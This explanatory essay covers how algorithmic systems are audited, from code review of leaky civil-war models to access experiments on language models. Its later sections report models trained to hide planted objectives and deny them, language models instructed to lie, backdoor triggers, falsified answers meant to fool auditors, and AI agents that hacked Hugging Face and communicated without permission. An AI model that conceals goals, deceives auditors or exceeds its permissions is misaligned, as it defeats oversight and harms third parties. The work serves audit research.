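A stress test can show that a model fails, but often not why. An auditor with the source code can look for the cause, and can also find mistakes that make a weak model look strong in every test its developers run. In political science, such mistakes made complex models appear to predict civil wars better than older methods did. The advantage disappeared when two researchers corrected the code and reran it.

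### What a reviewer reads

The code for a machine-learning model usually begins by joining tables, such as a list of benefit recipients and a list of past checks. If a household appears three times in the second table, the join can turn it into three nearly identical records. A reviewer counts the rows before and after each join and investigates any difference.

Next, the code splits the records into training and test data. If it splits them at random, copies of one household's record may end up in both sets, and the model can do well on the test by memorising them. Different records of the same person cause a similar problem. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a study of tissue samples that had the same patients in its training and test data, although its stated aim was to predict gene mutations in new patients.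 If a model is meant to forecast, the test data should also come from a later period than the training data.

Preprocessing is what the code does to the data before training, such as filling in missing values, choosing variables, or copying rare cases so that they count for more. Any step that learns something from the data should use only the training data. If developers copy rare cases before splitting the data into training and test sets, for instance, the test set will contain duplicates of training cases.

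The reviewer then compares the loss function and decision threshold in the code with the documentation. They also look for poor error handling, such as code that records an income of zero whenever the income database doesn't respond, and for special rules that exempt some cases from the normal process. They check the logs to see how often each of these defaults and rules applied.

Software versions matter because libraries change their defaults. Version 0.22 of scikit-learn raised the default number of trees in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, from 10 to 100. The same code can therefore train different models on two computers with different versions of the library, unless the developers set the number themselves. Finally, the reviewer checks that the live system comes from the code under review, for example by rebuilding the system from that code and comparing hashes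 of the two builds.

The same line of code can be harmless with one dataset and ruin the results with another, so the reviewer has to run the code as well as read it. For example, how missing values are filled in hardly matters if 1% are missing, but it can determine the result if 95% are. The reviewer first reruns the training unchanged to see whether it gives the reported figures, then reruns it with each suspected mistake corrected to measure its effect. Ideally, the reviewer repeats both runs with several random seeds.

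### Rerunning the civil-war models

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. They consider this number a minimum, because most of the reviews examined only the text of the papers, not the code. They then studied one field in depth, searching for recent papers that predict civil wars from facts such as a country's income and political system. They found 12 that tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data.

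Four of the 12 papers claimed that complex models, such as random forests, predicted civil wars better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four and no errors in the other eight. Readers could not have found the errors from the papers alone. This table gives the AUCs for three of the four, from the longer preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022).

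| Paper | Best complex model, reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang, 2019 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Muchlinski's team tested its model on 896 records, of which 19 were outbreaks of war. More than 95% of the values in this test set were missing, which the paper did not mention, and 70 of the 90 variables were empty. To fill the gaps, the team combined the training and test data and ran software that also used the outcomes.

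An example with invented numbers shows how this reveals the answers. The only variable is farm exports as a share of the economy, and all four test records are missing its value.

| Record | Outcome | Original value | Filled in before the split, using outcomes | Filled in after the split, from training data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | War | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Training 2 | War | 10% | 10% | 10% |
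| Training 3 | Peace | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Training 4 | Peace | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Test 1 | War | missing | 12% | 9% |
| Test 2 | War | missing | 12% | 9% |
| Test 3 | Peace | missing | 6% | 9% |
| Test 4 | Peace | missing | 6% | 9% |

A model trained on the first four records learns to predict war when farm exports are above about 9%. If the software fills each gap with the average for that record's outcome, the model gets all four test records right and has an AUC of 1, although the test data contained no information about farm exports. The correct procedure is to split the data first and fill the gaps without using the outcomes, which nobody knows when making a real forecast. Every gap then gets 9%, the training average, so the model gives all four test records the same score and its AUC is 0.5.

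Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the effect with a simulation. They created 2,000 records with one variable, from which the best possible model could predict war with about 69% accuracy. They then deleted a growing share of the variable's values and filled the gaps with the 2016 paper's method. The measured accuracy kept rising, even though deleting data should make prediction harder.

The leak helped the complex models most. In the 2016 paper's data, the filled-in values for years of peace were bunched together. A random forest can learn that values within a narrow range mean peace, whereas a logistic regression can learn only that war becomes more or less likely as values rise.

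The other two papers in the table reused the filled-in dataset. Wang had written one of two published critiques of the 2016 paper, but neither critique identified the leak, which remained in the revised code that Muchlinski's team published in reply.

The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, had a simpler fault. Its inputs included variables that revealed the answer, such as how long the war lasted. Removing them lowered the best complex model's accuracy from 99.0% to 97.4%. The paper had compared its models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time, but a rule that predicts the same outcome as the previous year is right 97.5% of the time.

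These corrections remove the evidence that complex models are better, but they don't prove that logistic regression is as good. With only 19 wars in the test data, an AUC of around 0.66 has a margin of error of more than 0.1 either way, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance. Kapoor and Narayanan also don't endorse testing on data that are 95% empty. Tiny samples were a wider problem in the field. Another of the 12 papers had 11 outbreaks of war in its test data and reported an AUC of 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models.

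### Inside a hiring company's code

The researchers who reran the civil-war models could download everything they needed. Companies seldom publish their code and data, but in 2020 the hiring company pymetrics let a team from Northeastern University examine its system. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit.

Employers use pymetrics to screen job applicants. For each job, 50 to 100 of the employer's best current staff play 12 short games based on psychological tests. A model learns to distinguish their play from that of other people in the pymetrics database, who stand in for likely applicants. Applicants then play the same games, and the model sorts them into three tiers, typically the top 30%, the next 20% and the rest. The company claimed that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule. It checked each model on a separate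 group of players, usually more than 10,000, who had given their gender and ethnicity.

The company and the auditors agreed on five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the documentation describes? | Yes, for two genders and five ethnic groups |
| Do the models use gender or ethnicity as inputs? | No |
| Can faulty or manipulated data get a biased model past the test? | The auditors could not do it |
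| Are there safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by staff? | Yes, but they depend on manual review |
| Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the test? | Not substantially |

The auditors received eight notebooks, files that combine code with its results. One was the blank template that data scientists at pymetrics start from. Six came from recent projects; pymetrics chose five at random and added one in which the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last came with all the data for a finished project, and the auditors did most of their work on it. They worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided and did not tell the company which tests they were planning.

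To attack the bias test, the auditors played a client who supplies manipulated data, for example by having one employee play the games 50 times and passing the results off as those of 50 people. With some of the manipulated data, the software could not find a model that passed the bias test, so the process stopped. With other data, it still found a fair model.

The safeguards involving staff were weaker. The code let a data scientist upload a model without running the bias test, and the live system did not repeat the test. Instead, the data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist then reviewed. Wilson and colleagues judged this reasonable because it would take two people to release a biased model on purpose. An automatic test at upload would still be easy to add, and it would also work when both people are careless.

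Missing values were a concern here too, because the company replaced them with the median for all players, even though some groups had more gaps than others and groups played differently. In one of the auditors' two statistical tests, men and women differed on 30 of the 64 measurements taken from the games. The auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and repeated the bias test, and the model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. The company's own check covers only the 50th and 70th percentiles, so an employer who wants just the top tenth of applicants would need another test.

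The auditors could not establish whether the people in the bias test resembled real applicants. The group included only players who had volunteered their details, which pymetrics said was over 75% of them, and its makeup depended on which employers had used the service before. The auditors also took it on trust that the notebooks were representative. As a check, they watched a data scientist train, test and release a model, which is weaker evidence than rebuilding a released model and comparing it with the original.

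Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. After giving the company 30 days to fix any problems, the auditors could publish anything except its source code, data and internal manuals. They posted the contract and the budget online, and argued that few people could afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted as objective. These terms protect well against pressure over the results. However, four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The paper states that they did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

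The audit's scope is easier to criticise than its funding. The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black men or Asian women. They also did not examine whether the games predict how well people do a job. A system that scored applicants at random would pass the four-fifths rule if the groups were large enough, but it would reject people for no reason. Pymetrics' training method doesn't show that the games predict job performance either, because it compares an employer's best staff with outsiders, not with colleagues who do the same job badly.

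Wilson and colleagues reply that, as computer scientists, they were not qualified to judge the games. They list the question as open and urge pymetrics to publish the validation studies it showed them in confidence. Their lack of expertise is a fair reason for leaving the question out, but a psychologist could have joined the team. An employer who hears only that pymetrics "passed the audit" may well assume that the games work.

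### Reading the code behind X's feed

Twitter published much of the code for its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023, but withheld the training data, the trained models' parameters, the code for recommending ads, and code that might help people evade its safety systems.

Readers could still learn from the code roughly how the system worked. It collected candidate posts and predicted how likely the user was to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each one. It then multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results to score the post. It also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for other users. Messing used the code in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* to refute a rumour that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine.

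Twitter's code did not include the weights its algorithm gives to interactions such as likes and replies. Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers who reran the civil-war models, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that platforms change these weights often and therefore store them elsewhere. In the weights Twitter published separately, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

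As with a chatbot's reward signals, the choice of weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying to it. If a like counts 1 and a reply 27, A scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 and B scores 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85. If a reply also counts 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07. B ranks first only when a reply counts more than 3, so someone who has the formula but not the weights cannot tell which post comes first.

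Outsiders had the weights but could not calculate the probabilities, because the release did not include the models that predict them. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) notes that nobody could replicate the main ranking model from the release, so it studied the feed from outside, using counts of how often people had seen each post. The multiplier for subscribers was also less informative than it looked. Narayanan points out that doubling a post's score does not double its audience, since its reach also depends on how users respond.

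The company, by then called X, updated this code in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the roughly 615,000 lines to the data or model behind it. They stopped when they reached the source or could trace no further in the published code. The published code ended at 13 points, including both ranking models.

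The auditors also checked whether the current feed used each piece of code. Three pipelines from 2023 were still in the repository although nothing called them, and their files referred to 36 settings that the release no longer defined. Without this check, the audit would have reported those settings as missing parts of the live system.

The multipliers for subscribers were also gone, or remained only in unused code. The ranking model now receives the author's verification status as an input and could use it to raise or lower a post's score. Readers of the 2023 code could see that paying increased a post's score and by how much, but they can't tell from the 2025 code whether it still does.

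Bekavac and Mayer could establish that a reply by a subscriber whom the user doesn't follow must be less than 48 hours old, and that the code multiplies its score by 0.75 twice, leaving about 56% of the original, unless X has changed the default settings. But the published code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero, so running it with those defaults would give every post a base score of zero. The code can also remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as spam or violent, but the release doesn't include Grok's instructions or its definitions of the labels.

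One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations. The audit found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment, but it could not rule out that other X systems use the label.

X published a new system in a separate repository in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised all the code for recommending ordinary posts and ads, with monthly updates. In the introduction to the May version, X (2026) describes a model based on Grok that predicts 15 actions from the user's past behaviour, and gives the scoring formula, again without the weights. One of the 15 actions is lingering on a post. Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of lingering from the 2023 formula, because people linger on trashy content that they would never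 choose to share. Readers can now see that X predicts lingering, but they need the weight to know how much it counts towards a post's score.

The May version also includes a small trained model, so outsiders can for the first time run the whole process. They could, for example, change one item in a user's history and see which posts move up. But X calls this a "mini" model. The one that ranks the real feed is presumably much larger and may respond differently.

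X also states that it has removed every hand-designed input and most hand-written rules, and that the model does "all the heavy lifting". This makes the code easier to read but less informative, because whatever replaced those rules is in the trained parameters.

Much of a learned system's behaviour depends on things outside the source code, such as the parameters, the training data and the settings that operators change from day to day. Narayanan argues that the data matter much more than the code, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Reviewers of the civil-war models and of pymetrics could measure the effect of a line of code because they also had data to run it on.

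X could fill some of the gaps without releasing its users' data. Bekavac and Mayer ask for the current weights and settings, Grok's instructions and its accuracy on each label, a list of the code in use, and new releases whenever the live system changes. The list of code would hardly help spammers, though X might reasonably object that some of the other disclosures would.

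## How much access an auditor needs: experiments

Code reviewers learn most when they also have data to run the code on, but researchers disagree about how much access other audits need. Some think an auditor with only black-box access will miss serious faults, while others consider it enough for many purposes. Companies resist granting more access, citing trade secrets and privacy. Since 2025, several teams have studied the question by building models with known faults and measuring how well auditors with different levels of access detect them.

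### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough for an audit. The first is that auditors cannot try every possible prompt, so they have to guess which ones matter. For instance, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and an auditor who never types that phrase will not see the fault, however many other prompts they try.

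The other four reasons concern what an auditor can conclude from the outputs. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may be safe, or a separate filter may have blocked the request, and an auditor with black-box access can't test the two separately. The results also depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to do well on them. Explanations that auditors infer from a model's inputs and outputs are often wrong, as are language models' explanations of their own answers. Finally, black-box results offer little help with fixing a model, other than by training it on the examples it failed, and that may not remove the cause of the failures.

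With the model's parameters, an auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would change the output, and use this to search for failures instead of relying on trial and error. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose parameters were secret, by working on open models first. An auditor with full access can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a dangerous ability that safety training suppressed comes back. The company's own test results also help the auditor focus on what the company has not tested.

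Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of internal access with a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. Conversations can only turn up examples of pandering or fail to. An auditor with white-box access could train a classifier on the model's internal activity. If the classifier could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not treat them differently. (A capable model very probably does register the difference, though, and then the test settles nothing.)

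A working auditor soon rejected all five points. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) accepts that black-box tests don't locate or repair faults, but leaves that job to engineers. An audit decides whether something is going wrong, and an auditor who also earns money from repairs has an incentive to find repairable problems. On this view, a model's reasoning doesn't matter as long as the model consistently passes a good set of tests. The auditor also doesn't need to test every possible input, because they examine all the available records of how the system treated real people.

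That is a sensible way to audit a scoring system already in use, but it requires more than black-box access because somebody has to hand over the records of past decisions. mathbabe cites the health-care score that put Black patients at a disadvantage. Researchers found that bias only because they also had the patients' health records.

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the structure of the untrained model and the trained model. Only the trained model determines how a system behaves, so they conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query it. Queries reveal little of a company's technology, and auditors can run them before a system is released and use the same test on systems with quite different designs.

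What else an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor cannot learn from queries what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which may matter in court. Around 2017, for example, Facebook gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like when it ranked posts. This unintentionally amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the choice or drop it.

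The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their paper, Cen and Alur agree that broader access allows deeper audits, and say they want to find out how much black-box access can achieve. Casper and colleagues conclude only that more access allows more scrutiny, and that auditors should report how much access they had. These conclusions are hard to dispute, but a regulator can't use them to determine how much access is enough to answer a particular question.

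### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the team limited to an API, an interface for sending requests to the model, did not find the objective, while a team with the model's parameters and training data did.

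This suggests that access matters, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The teams may also have differed in skill. When a team has both the parameters and the training data, its result doesn't show which of them made the difference. And no one can repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

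Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They made versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

The team made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then trained every version not to admit the behaviour when asked. Half of the versions learned only from examples of good concealment. The other half also had confessions as examples of what to avoid, and this method worked better.

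The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
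| Writing the user's next message, varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the auditor sends plain text without the markers of a conversation, and the model continues it. This tool and the two below it in the table made almost no difference when the agent wrote all the prompts itself. Success rose only when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. The access was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from better prompts. An auditor with an ordinary chat window might not have even this access, because chat software normally adds the conversation markers.

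White-box tools, which read or changed the model's internal activity, did worse than the best black-box tools. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On those models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, while text completion with varied prompts reached 87%. Asking these models to continue a document may have brought out what they had read, because they had learned from ordinary documents. With models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, the best tool added only about 2 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

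The problem was partly due to the agent. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where that was available. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads. In one case, a white-box tool detected activity related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

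White-box tools did help the agent find some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable concepts, and 14 with a tool that describes the activity in words. But it succeeded in 15 attempts using text completion with varied prompts.

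These results are evidence against the idea that more access automatically improves an audit. They are weaker evidence that a model's internals are of little use, because the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might get more out of the same tools. The agent also had an easier task than a real auditor, since it knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. The narrow training that planted each behaviour may leave clearer traces than an unintended fault would. None of the tools gave the agent access to the training data, which a successful team in the human game had.

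### Estimating a fairness gap

Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a neural network trained on cases for which the researchers knew the right answer, and they measured its computing power by its number of parameters. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times on each of three tasks.

In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 tiny classifiers, each with five inputs and 865 parameters, to have gaps of different sizes. For each estimate, the probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, along with the classifier's responses. At the lowest level of access, it received only yes-or-no predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction, then the activity of the hidden layers, which are the stages of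 calculation between input and output.

| Resource increased | Fall in the average error |
|---|---|
| Queries, from 4 to 100 (with larger probes) | 4 to 10 percentage points |
| Probe size, from 500 to 200,000 parameters | 2 to 10 points |
| Access, from predictions to all hidden layers | 1 to 3 points |

Access beyond the model's outputs matters little here because the gap depends only on those outputs, which a black-box auditor can see. On this question, the experiment supports Cen and Alur.

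Computing power appears valuable partly because of how the experiment was designed. Anyone can calculate the gap without a neural network, by subtracting one selection rate from another. With 100 queries, the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide, so their poor performance is unsurprising. The probe had also been trained on 1,155 similar classifiers whose gaps the team had measured, an advantage that a real auditor lacks.

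An auditor who simply subtracts one group's rate from the other's can use the sample-size formula applied to Amsterdam's model to calculate how many queries to make. With 50 people per group and rates near one half, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.196, or about 20 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

| People in each group | Margin of error |
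|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 770 | 5 points |
| 4,800 | 2 points |
| 19,200 | 1 point |

Small samples also make fair models look unfair, because the gap is usually reported as an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction count as a gap. If a model selects exactly half of each group, an auditor who tests 50 people from each will measure a gap of about 8 percentage points on average. With 4,800 from each, the average falls to 0.8 points.

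When the margin of error is wide, the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, much as a court does. Suppose the law allows a gap of 5 points, and an auditor with 50 people per group measures 15. The true gap could plausibly be from zero to 35 points. This evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption, so the system passes if the law presumes that it complies and fails if the law presumes that it doesn't. With 4,800 people per group, the range would be 13 to 17 points, and the system would fail under either presumption.

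The presumption also affects how much evidence a company has reason to share, because a company the law presumes compliant gains nothing by helping the auditor collect more, while one that has to prove its compliance will want the larger sample.

Finding 4,800 people from one group may be difficult. If the group makes up 10% of applicants, an auditor who relies on past records needs about 48,000 records. An auditor with black-box access can instead submit equal numbers of applicants from both groups, as long as the invented or borrowed applicants resemble real ones.

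Changing only the group field for the same people, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, requires a much smaller sample. If the change alters the decision for 5% of people, a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 480 people, each scored twice. But this measures only the direct effect of that field, not the effect of stand-ins such as postcodes.

### Detecting substituted answers

A larger sample doesn't help if the developer falsifies the model's answers. Suppose a hiring model selects 60% of one group and 45% of another, and the auditor submits 4,800 applicants from each. The developer could change 720 answers in the second group from no to yes. The auditor would then measure a gap of zero, with a margin of error of only 2 percentage points.

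In their second task, Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers to test whether a probe could detect this kind of cheating. For each query, the probe saw either the model's real response or its response to a different input. The researchers chose that input to resemble the original as closely as possible while getting the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

The table shows the AUC for telling honest responses from substituted ones, averaged over different numbers of queries and sizes of probe.

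| What the auditor sees | Approximate average AUC |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.50 |
| Raw score as well | 0.58 |
| Last hidden layer as well | 0.64 |
| Middle hidden layer as well | 0.64 |
| First hidden layer as well | 0.69 |

With predictions alone, the probe did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whether the model gave it to this applicant or to a similar one. The auditor could notice the substitution only by already knowing how the model treats each applicant. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps the most information about which input the model actually processed. The averages include runs with only one query per model, where even full access helped little. Performance improved up to about 100 queries and then levelled off.

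The results of black-box audits, which Cen and Alur describe as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, are faithful only if the answers come from the system that the company really uses. An auditor who queries the company's own server cannot check this from yes-or-no answers. Casper and colleagues discuss an arrangement with the same weakness, in which auditors write their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to be run on the real one. This protects the model's parameters, but the auditor still has to trust whoever runs the tests.

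The researchers assumed that a cheating developer would match the confidence of the substituted response to that of the original. Without this matching, the raw score alone allowed almost perfect detection, because the substituted inputs were close to the model's dividing line between yes and no. The researchers also assumed that the developer would pass on the hidden-layer activity for the substituted input unaltered. A developer who can swap an answer might falsify this activity too, though doing so consistently would be harder.

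An auditor with the parameters could settle the matter by running the model on the original input and comparing the answers, but would still have to confirm that the parameters are those of the live system. The experiment did not include this comparison, so it underestimates how much full white-box access helps. The auditor could also compare the answers with decisions that real applicants received, if the applicants or the company will share them.

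### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes after being told to be truthful and sometimes after being told to deceive. For example, when told to deceive, Llama called Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, a traditional dish. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it normally judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

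This table gives the average AUC over the four models for the largest probe.

| What the auditor sees | 100 labelled replies | 3,000 labelled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Probabilities of its words as well | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain came from the hidden layer closest to the output. A probe trained on 100 replies with this layer did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 replies without it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A company could therefore give this kind of auditor most of what it needs without giving access to the whole model.

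But the benefit of seeing the hidden layers varied by model. With 3,000 replies and a smaller probe, the text alone gave an AUC of 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Adding the hidden layers raised the AUC by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Results for Mistral also kept improving as the probe used deeper layers. A rule about access that works for one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

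Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on other kinds of lies. Some models had denied knowing the answer to a question about weapons or hacking after the user announced a harmful purpose. Others had picked a wrong answer to such a question or described their own character falsely. With full access and the most training data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. It was 0.49 for Llama's wrong answers and 0.47 for Mistral's, no better than guessing.

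More training data or greater access sometimes made probes worse at detecting lies. For probes with access to hidden layers, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 replies lowered the average AUC on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028. More data hurt in seven of the eleven combinations of model and lie and helped in the other four. On wrong answers to dangerous questions, probes that saw only the text and word probabilities did better than those that also saw the hidden layers.

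Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, which would leave traces in the hidden layers. This is plausible because every lie in the training data followed such an instruction. On Llama, the probes' performance fell least for the false self-descriptions, where the instructions could also tell the model to lie.

An auditor can check for this problem by leaving whole categories of lie out of the probe's training data and then testing the probe on them. But an auditor searching for deception that nobody planted has no labelled examples of it, so the probe has to work on an unfamiliar kind of lie. For that task, 0.67 is a better guide to the probe's performance than 0.99, and even 0.67 is an average over lies that researchers had thought to provoke.

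## Outside assessors inside OpenAI

A company usually decides what auditors of its systems can see, whereas researchers made that decision in the experiments on access. Twice in 2026, OpenAI let outsiders work in its offices and study material that it had rarely shown to anyone else. In August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, non-profits that study risks from AI, published an investigation of a hacking incident caused by OpenAI's agents. In November, OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations.

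### Six days on site

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders study the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their visit and their findings.

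The investigators planned to spend two days on site at the end of July but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. On the second visit, they asked how OpenAI had compiled the data and ran more experiments. On the third, they received a fuller set of transcripts after pointing out gaps. The extra days allowed them to correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project, and didn't learn until the third visit that it was an agent's name.

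OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the investigation did not assess, which was whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. The dates also excluded relevant events. OpenAI said in a conference presentation that its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. Readers can therefore learn a great deal about the agents' behaviour in that period, but not whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack or has made another less likely.

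The evidence was mainly more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. The transcripts included the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Each investigator would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day for the team to finish them all in the six days. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

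METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised its normal usage limits, so the agents that did the reading were presumably OpenAI models too. They may share blind spots with the models whose transcripts they read. Having another developer's model reread a random sample would be a useful check, though OpenAI might not want its transcripts on a competitor's servers.

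Even complete records cover only what the agents did on one occasion. To find out how often a model would do the same again, an auditor has to run it several times under the same conditions.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 raw excerpts from the chains of thought. Their private report to the company contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of the public report that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing "that was important to our conclusions".

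That statement is valuable because the authors could have withheld it. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the authors describe the gap, they would have had to change the wording, and readers would have noticed. But the authors could vouch only for material they had seen, and they knew their data did not include all the agents' communications.

The authors admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical, and that is a better reason for caution than the redactions are.

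### The September pledges

Outside assessors used to get a few days with a nearly finished model. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had two weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5, and the UK AI Security Institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company monitors all its internal use of a model.

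The contracts also restricted what testers could disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts that required testers to get written approval before publishing and made anything they discovered by using an unreleased model confidential. One excerpt made the contract's own terms confidential too. A tester who found a fault in an unreleased model therefore needed permission to disclose it, and perhaps also to say that the contract prevented disclosure.

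In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies promised much more. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links their call to slow the pace of AI development to *We must pace the frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, were to be the first step. Anthropic pledged to give them the same level of access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

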